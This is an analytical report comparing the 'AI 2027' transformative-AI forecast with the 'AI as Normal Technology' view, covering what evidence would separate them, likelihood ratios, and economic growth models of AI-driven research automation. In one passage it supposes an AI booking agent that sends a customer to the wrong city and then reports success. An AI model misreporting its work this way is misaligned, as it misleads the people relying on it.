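# Testable predictions that separate transformative-AI forecasts from normal-technology forecasts

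## The two forecasts and how an observation can tell them apart

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy and the pace of invention fall broadly into two groups. Under the transformative-AI forecast, AI will automate research and invention, causing a sharp break in the pace of progress and growth. Under the normal-technology forecast, AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, but its effects will spread over decades because adoption is slow. Economists call such technologies general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Both groups of forecasters think AI is at least this important. They disagree about how AI improves and who has to use it before it changes much, so they expect the world to look different in the meantime.

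The best-known version of each forecast appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses human abilities within a few years. Two weeks later, by coincidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They describe what they consider the median outcome and expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades.

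Many economists stand between the two camps. They take automated research seriously as a source of growth and then ask what would hold it back. The next section covers their models. But in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their expectations about labour seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who work on the subject. If they are right, a fair number of economists expect less from AI than the normal-technology camp does, even though many readers take that camp for the sceptics.

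Other commentators agree with each forecast in part. In a May 2026 post for *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the slow account of the labour market because growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even in jobs that looked exposed. Thompson disagrees with them about danger, writing that if the argument for superintelligence is correct, AI that builds AI could rapidly develop terrifying capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two forecasts can be coherently combined on the economic question, because each relies on a different account of cause and effect. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

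### From capability to use to output

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary by Steve Newman that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, describes the other two as adoption, in which individuals, teams and firms choose to use the products, and diffusion, in which processes, organisational structures, laws and norms change to suit them. In the rest of this report, diffusion means the whole spread of a technology through an economy, including both adoption and the changes in working practice that follow. Narayanan's slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the four stages with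 a language model, a code editor built on the model, individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and extremely personalised software.

Later stages also affect earlier ones, because developers learn from products that fail in use, and the next invention depends on what they learned. On this account, the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole cycle. Newman contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of games against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken about two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads.

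The *AI 2027* forecast puts a feedback loop in AI research before wider use of AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names AI companies, the government and the military as the three adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they can immediately use each new model for AI research. Better models then produce better research, which produces better models. The AI Futures Project expects this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, to begin within two to ten years of the 2025 reply. It expects wider use and higher output to follow, when AI far more capable than today's can help remove obstacles, including red tape.

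The two chains share most of their links. The quarrel is over four of them.

One disagreement is whether AI capability can rise far without use in the world. Narayanan holds that AI can learn to handle rare and awkward cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. The AI Futures Project team replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They conclude that the supposed speed limit amounts to an assumption that AI will keep needing far more data than people do. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described how the limit might loosen in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan published in April 2025. Cotra said that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand.

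The two sides also disagree about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes and answers, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. They also suspect that researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, so more papers need not mean more progress. The AI Futures Project team accept the word "gradual". They write that their own model has no jumps, only a curve that becomes very steep, and they compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

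The camps also disagree about whether the most cautious or the most eager adopters set the pace. The section on surveys and records of AI use covers this disagreement.

The last disagreement is about how far AI can surpass people at real-world tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how far error in such tasks can be reduced, and that skilled teams with simple tools are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project team agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason for it to be at the human level, since the record for human forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has no date, but anyone can test it by running a forecasting contest.

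Each part of the chain has its own measures, and much confusion comes from reading one as if it were another.

| Part of the chain | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time |
| Use within AI research | AI R&D automation | The performance by AI of the work of building better AI |
| Use within AI research, or any other work | Uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up a piece of work or a whole research programme |
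| Use in the economy | Adoption rate | The share of firms or people who use AI at all |
| Use in the economy | Intensity of use | The hours or tasks for which users turn to AI |
| Output | Labour productivity | Output per hour worked |
| Output | Total factor productivity (TFP) | Output per unit of all inputs combined, the usual statistical measure of technical progress |

Output figures have a known distortion called the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on reorganising, but statisticians do not count that spending as investment, so measured productivity first understates the gains and later overstates them.

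### The likelihood ratio

An observation helps us choose between two forecasts only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the transformative-AI forecast divided by its probability under the normal-technology forecast. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio gives the updated odds.

*odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds before*

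Suppose a reader gives each forecast a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that the probability of AI systems matching human experts on the standard tests of AI ability by 2028 is 90% under the transformative-AI forecast and 85% under the normal-technology forecast. If AI systems do match the experts by then, the achievement may be remarkable, but the reader will have learned almost nothing about which forecast is right. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so the reader should raise the probability of the transformative-AI forecast only from 50% to about 51%.

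An event might have a probability of 60% under the transformative-AI forecast and 5% under the normal-technology forecast. An example might be a finding by outside auditors, before a fixed date, that AI does nearly all the research at a leading AI company and that the research now runs several times faster. The ratio of the two probabilities is 12, so a reader who starts at even odds moves to 12 to 1 in favor of the transformative-AI forecast, or about 92%. A doubter who starts at 1 to 9, or 10%, moves to 12 to 9, or about 57%, so both readers now consider that forecast the more likely one.

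If the date passes without the event, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and the reader who began at even odds now gives the transformative-AI forecast a probability of about 30%. At even odds the event has only a 32.5% chance, so a test of this kind will usually move opinion modestly towards the normal-technology forecast and occasionally move it much further the other way.

Ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent once a forecast is assumed. Ten record test scores with a ratio of 1.06 each would raise a reader's confidence in a forecast from 50% to about 64% if they met that condition. But the same general progress lies behind all ten, so the nine after the first add very little evidence.

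All these percentages are illustrations. Real ones are hard to obtain because Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to attach probabilities to the predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Anyone who wants a ratio has to estimate one of its two probabilities by judgement.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor reworked until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

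The authors define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, they all broadly expect AI to behave as a normal technology. People whose tasks AI takes over will move to other tasks, and industries will hand over work slowly as they come to trust the systems. The authors also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it is coming, how soon, and whether a laboratory can build it without long experience of the outside world.

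Their shared forecasts up to 2029 are more carefully hedged than most retellings suggest.

They expect AI to match or beat human experts within a few years on most existing benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI ability. They think a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models when they wrote. These benchmarks include exam questions, software repair and small research projects.

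Both sides write that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris through an ordinary website, though neither predicts this failure. They compare AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by accident and then report success. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

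The signatories from both camps expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They also expect that early 2029 will probably look much like 2025, with people still employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. That last expectation has already proved wrong in mathematics, as the section on AI's share of scientific results describes. Because both camps shared it, its failure supports the transformative-AI forecast only to the extent that people who hold that forecast had thought independent discovery more likely than the other camp did.

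Because of these agreements, many of the indicators in news reports do little to separate the two forecasts. Both camps expected record benchmark scores, and both expected AI agents that sometimes buy the wrong ticket. Steady employment figures in 2027 would fit either forecast, as would slow adoption of AI in hospitals or law firms, because both camps expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives. Even the automation of a large part of AI research would fit both. The authors agree that some other part of the process would then become the bottleneck, so research as a whole would speed up, but not dramatically. A company's announcement that AI writes most of its code is therefore weak evidence. A measurement of how much faster its whole research programme now moves would be far stronger.

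Benchmarks can help a little to tell the two forecasts apart if their results are compared with the pace of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and that a system could beat people at fixing software in a test without being ready to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test performance and real work but considers it smaller. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close the automation of AI research is. If AI masters those tests but research at AI companies hardly speeds up, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the gap is larger.

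Both sides think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but they may differ enough in confidence for the outcome to help tell the forecasts apart. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* wrote that they shared this expectation "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI in the Asterisk essay were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, and they have revised their dates since. If, for illustration, "only barely" means 60% and the normal-technology probability is 95%, then the absence of strong AGI in early 2029 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 for the *AI 2027* forecast over the normal-technology one. A reader who began at even odds would then give the *AI 2027* forecast a 39% probability. If strong AGI arrived before 2029, the ratio would be 8 and the same reader would give it 89%.

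### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan has said specifically what evidence would shift his view, mostly in the April 2025 conversation in which he and Cotra tried to find observations on which their views differ.

The best-known condition concerns a personal assistant. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that in 2025 or 2026 someone offered a fairly general assistant that worked out of the box and could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied that this would be a big shift. Several separate barriers had held such products back, including unreliability, cost and the ease with which outsiders can slip instructions to an AI agent. If developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how, and his evaluation would change significantly. To meet this condition, the assistant has to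 work without special preparation for people who depend on it, so a product launch alone is not enough. Cotra's window closes at the end of 2026.

Narayanan would find it "super convincing" if a small team made an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. He thinks developers can learn to make agents reliable only by deploying them, so an agent that became reliable without deployment would count against his view that further capability depends on use. For the same reason, he said the most convincing experiment would be to develop any real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also count it as strong evidence if a model learned an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook as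 well as if it had trained on plenty of text. Cotra had found an existing attempt unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent, and Narayanan agreed that fluency was the right standard.

Cotra also described a hypothetical case in which AI companies' internal records showed AI systems rising to the level of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

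Cotra and *AI 2027* treat recursive self-improvement as the centre of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the September 2025 post in AI as Normal Technology that it is not a crux for them. The obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, they argued, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Yet they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) moved this qualification into the main text of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He also maintained that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out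 of work. An announcement that a company had achieved recursive self-improvement would therefore raise his doubts without settling the dispute. Rapid effects outside the company after such an achievement would count heavily against him.

He and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a poor model does not support their forecast, nor does a breakthrough refute it. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they objected that this reaction made no sense.

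The *AI 2027* authors forecast that recursive self-improvement will start within two to ten years of mid-2025, and they think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade. If AI is still a tool in human-directed research in 2035, they will have been wrong about what they care most about. Evidence against the forecast could come sooner, if AI carries out nearly all of a company's research work and progress continues at its former pace. This would count against the forecast even if the automation arrived on schedule, since the authors expect a dramatic acceleration once automation is complete. They also revise their dates in response to evidence. Between April and November 2025, intervening events and a better model moved Kokotajlo's median from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

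### Can a forecast with few early commitments be tested?

The AI Futures Project team complain that they could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. The team had to guess from an analogy in the original essay, which compares a forecaster today to someone trying to foresee electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. The analogy suggests a gap of 50 to 100 years, but the team could not tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor would accept 25 or 200. To make their own forecasts testable, the team publish dates and detailed scenarios that readers can hold them to.

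Narayanan and Kapoor reject the demand for a scenario of their own. When *AI 2027* asks what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to answer the same question about 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other camp's assumptions. Narayanan proposes testing whole worldviews instead. In his conversation with Cotra, he suggested that each side choose a set of indicators, that researchers gather the data, and that people then judge which worldview fits better. He said that a claim such as "the outside world limits the speed of AI development" is too loose for a forecasting website that needs a yes or a no, but that it can still be tested with more work and some human judgement.

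This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A likelihood ratio requires only an event to which the two camps assign different probabilities, not a dated scenario from either camp, and the normal-technology forecast does make some events very improbable. Its proponents agreed in the Asterisk essay that their view will have failed or ceased to be useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade.

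That deadline is hard to apply for two reasons. First, Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, and they have argued that people may not recognise AGI even after someone has built it. People could therefore dispute whether the forecast had failed. Second, they offer their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and want institutions to keep people in control of AI. If AI spreads slowly because governments and firms took this advice, an observer will learn little about how fast it could have spread.

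The transformative-AI forecast also has a weakness, because it may be hard to test early. Cotra worries most about a world in which companies use AI almost exclusively to build better AI and neglect ordinary products until the end, so the effects come late and all at once. Productivity statistics would show little change until shortly before then. We would also expect little change under the normal-technology forecast, so for some years the most public numbers may not distinguish the two. The absence of a boom in 2027 would be weak evidence against people who did not forecast one for that year.

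The remaining evidence is inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot see most of it, and both camps want more of it made available. Cotra asked for internal experiments on uplift and for records of how much authority companies give to their AI systems, and Narayanan strongly supported releasing such information. He and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early-warning system for the abilities they consider necessary, but not always sufficient, for large real-world effects. If agents cross the thresholds, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology, their claims about the other barriers will come under much more acute stress, because a lack of ability could no longer explain why little had changed.

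## What growth models predict and why they disagree

Economists' estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to well over ten points. Most of these economists divide the economy's work into tasks, assume that AI takes over some of them or makes them cheaper, and calculate the effect on output. They disagree about how many tasks AI will do and how soon, whether it will also speed up research, and how much the tasks left to people will limit overall growth.

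### Cost savings on existing tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making part of the economy cheaper to run raises total productivity by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage cost saving. For example, if a tenth of the economy becomes 5% cheaper to run, productivity rises by 0.5%.

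*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs beside those of a dozen other forecasts. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI could affect 20% of US tasks (the "exposed" tasks). Firms can profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost of the automated tasks. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so the 27% must be multiplied by labour's share of that cost. A share of about 57% reproduces Acemoglu's total.

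*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071*

With these inputs, AI raises TFP by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year total to less than 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while some of the later gains would have to come from tasks where the right decision depends heavily on context.

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula using their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Moderate increases in three inputs together can explain the gap, but no single input can. Exposure alone, for example, would have to rise above 190% of all tasks. The table below raises one input at a time and keeps the labour share at 57%. The higher inputs are illustrative, not Aghion and Bunel's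 own.

| Step | Exposed tasks | Share profitably automated | Saving on labour cost | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| More exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| More profitable automation | 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| Larger savings (Aghion and Bunel's result) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Still more automation (Goldman Sachs's result) | 60% | 75% | 40% | 10.3% | 1.03 |

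The last row needs a conversion from labour productivity to TFP. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Labour productivity usually gains more than TFP from a new technology, because firms also invest in more equipment. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity gains, so Goldman's estimate corresponds to roughly 1 percentage point of TFP growth a year.

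Goldman's economists also start their ten-year period later, once businesses have widely adopted the technology. In their historical cases, the boom started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses were using it. The lack of such a boost by 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against Goldman's forecast.

Researchers can measure each of these inputs, which makes the low estimates easier to check than most forecasts. Surveys of AI use can help measure the share of tasks that firms automate, and trials on real work can help measure the saving. Acemoglu's figures for exposure and profitable automation come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. If firms already use AI profitably on far more than 4.6% of tasks, the same formula gives a higher estimate without any change to Acemoglu's reasoning.

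A more basic limit of the formula is that it describes a one-time gain. Once firms have automated the tasks worth automating, growth returns to its old rate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, but by only 3.7% by 2075. The group leaves out new products and improvements in quality. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, looked only five years ahead because the method does not capture long-term transformation. The low estimates are therefore forecasts of what AI will do as a tool for today's work. They assume that AI does not speed up invention, whereas the transformative-AI forecast is mainly about faster invention.

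In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek accounted for AI's effect on invention by assuming a fixed increase in annual growth. They first assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18% over ten years. They then added one percentage point of growth a year, indefinitely, because more productive researchers and engineers would innovate faster. Output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a 33% rise in their baseline. Deriving the extra point rather than assuming it would require modeling where ideas come from.

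### When AI also produces ideas

Growth economists usually describe research with an ideas production function. A common version is:

*dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)*

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves. The symbols on the right have the following meanings.

- *A* is the level of technology. In AI research it can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a program gets out of a given amount of computing power.
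- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- *δ* is a constant that sets the scale.
- *λ* measures how well researchers can work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. At 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the speed.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At 0, the same effort produces the same percentage growth for ever. At 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that a given effort produces.

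While people do the research, technology can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, often written *r*, can therefore be estimated from past growth rates. If research effort grew by 20% a year and software efficiency by 24%, *r* would be 1.2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computing power, *C*, stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort becomes *A × C*. Substituting this into the function and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

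*growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)*

If λ is greater than β, so that *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, even without new chips. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same test in words, saying that an explosion is likely if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs used to produce them have grown.

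The difference would be hard to see at first. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after automation takes six months, and λ is 0.6. With β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With β at 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer. The first two doublings take 11.6 months in the accelerating case and 12.7 months in the slowing one, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. A thousandfold improvement takes 3.7 years in the accelerating case and 8.3 years in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, which physical limits would prevent.

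A burst of progress just after automation also would not show whether the process feeds itself. A company that replaces a thousand researchers with a million AI researchers should move faster at once, whatever the value of *r*, so only the later pace is informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes feedback loops, which are common in technology and have long existed in AI, from self-sustaining acceleration, which requires AI to speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The paper reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

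Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI software with much confidence. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration on its own. It gives higher odds to loops that involve hardware, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Those loops would be slower because they run through laboratories and factories.

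*R* is also a crude measure of research effort. The simple model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, but only greater capability lets them take on new tasks. Both parts of the resulting condition for an explosion are ratios of observable growth rates, so researchers could in principle check them before one began.

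The condition is easier to meet when progress in one field makes research in others more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors linked in this way and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

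A simplified version shows why. Suppose *r* is 0.8, so that software progress on its own slows down. If each 1% gain in software efficiency also brings in 0.3% more computing power, because higher sales pay for more chips, the combined figure is 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, which is just above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. Assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, it produced a singularity, the point at which the formula gives infinite growth, within six years. The general condition does not require full automation of software research, only that the combined feedback be strong enough. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks in AI research, and later sections examine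 the evidence on that.

### A model with growth above 20%

Growth could become explosive even if AI made no discoveries outside its own field. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory, find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Economies have always been able to accumulate machines faster than workers, and once machines can do the work, the slow growth of the human workforce is no longer a limit. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it alone.

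Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this mechanism quantitatively. In the model, investment buys chips and better software, and larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers", whose output is partly reinvested in AI. A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's consumption over time.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions: investors were unsure how far automation could go, AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated,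 about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

The model's predictions are poor for dates that can already be checked. Its default run predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion pledged to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho could not determine the reason for the gap. Investors may see obstacles that the model omits, or they may be investing too little.

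*GATE* leaves out some things that would slow growth. It has no limits on training data and no competition between firms, and it treats physical and mental tasks alike, so robots never run short. It also leaves out AI's effect on research in medicine, materials and other fields, which would speed up growth. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. They are best used as a conditional claim that growth should rise very sharply well before AI can do everything.

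### The tasks that AI cannot do

Other growth economists start from similar equations but expect decades of modest effects, mainly because tasks depend on one another. A drug company that can design molecules instantly still has to wait for clinical trials.

If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project instantly, the other 10 hours remain, so the project runs ten times as fast. If AI does its share only ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. In general, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up. This limit is 2 when AI speeds up half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so years of slow progress could be followed by a very fast finish.

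Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, production needs every task in fixed proportions, as in the 100-hour project. If it is below one, tasks are complements, and even an infinite supply of some tasks yields only finite output.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the slow tasks "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer now gives each user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. Jones accepts that growth may well accelerate, but argues that it will do so only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

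Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how slowly growth would accelerate. They estimated how automation had contributed to US growth since 1950, then simulated a future with automation in both production and research. In their simulation, output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Annual growth is higher by an average of about 0.2 points over the first twenty years and 0.7 points over the next twenty.

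Jones and Tonetti's model allows for explosive growth. An earlier paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate one path that ends in infinite income and another in which people keep a few tasks forever and growth eventually falls back. Output per person is very similar on both paths for the next 75 years. If they are right, economists will not be able to tell from growth statistics which path the economy is on during that time.

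Jones and Tonetti's numbers are provisional. They asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated, and they call this the weak link in their results. Their January 2026 draft put annual productivity growth at least 5 percentage points higher for machines than for workers, and their March draft lowered this gap to at least 3.

Weak links explain only part of the disagreement, though *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of it to them. GATE has weak links too, and its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. The speed of automation matters at least as much as the strength of the weak links. Suppose workers are spread evenly over all tasks, AI then supplies 30% of the tasks without limit, and the displaced workers move to the rest. Leaving capital aside, output rises 1.4-fold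 if tasks are needed in fixed proportions and about 2.5-fold with GATE's setting. Over five years, that is growth of about 7% a year in the first case and 20% in the second. Over fifty years, it is below 2% a year in both.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where machines everywhere improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, believing automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

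*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes the two forecasts by whether people remain necessary. They do if AI is a normal technology, because it complements human thinking, but transformative AI can replace human thinking in every essential task. In that case, the paper expects the bottleneck on growth to move from people to computing power and robots, so growth would depend on how fast the economy could build them.

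### Which predictions 2030 can separate

Measured productivity is too noisy to separate most of these forecasts soon. US labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). If other causes typically move annual growth by 0.8 points, average growth for 2027 to 2030 will still be uncertain by about 0.4 points. Two forecasts would then have to differ by at least 0.8 points before four years of data could reliably distinguish them. The productivity J-curve may also hide part of any gain.

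In the table, forecasts that share a letter overlap or are too close to tell apart by 2030. The data could separate the bottom of group A from the top of group B, but only if the gains in group B arrive on time. The forecast from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which used a similar task-based method, falls into both groups. Group C has only one forecast because a sustained gain of 2.8 points would stand out.

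The forecasts in group D mostly depend on how much AI can do, so ordinary growth in 2030 would not refute them if automation had not reached the level they assume. A more useful test measures both automation and growth. If AI were able to do 40% of economically useful tasks and world growth stayed near 3%, GATE would be wrong with or without its frictions. If AI had done all software research for six years, with some automation elsewhere, and growth was still ordinary, Davidson and colleagues' simulation would be wrong.

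The figures for group D exclude normal growth of about 2% a year for the United States and 3% for the world. Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 scenario, which Cunningham also lists, assumes AI will be able to do all work within 20 years.

| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Horizon | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | Ten years from 2024 | A |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 (productivity and GDP) | To 2035 | A |
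| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 (productivity) | Five years from 2025 | A |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | 0.2 (output per person) | To 2040 | A |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | Ten years | A and B |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 from tasks (TFP); 0.8–1.3 from comparison with electricity and computers | Ten years from 2024 | B |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (labour productivity) | Ten years after widespread adoption | B |
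| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 (productivity) | Ten years from 2023 | C |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE with frictions | About 9 | When AI can do 40% of tasks | D |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | About 11 | By 2040 | D |
| Korinek and Suh | About 16 | Full automation within 20 years | D |
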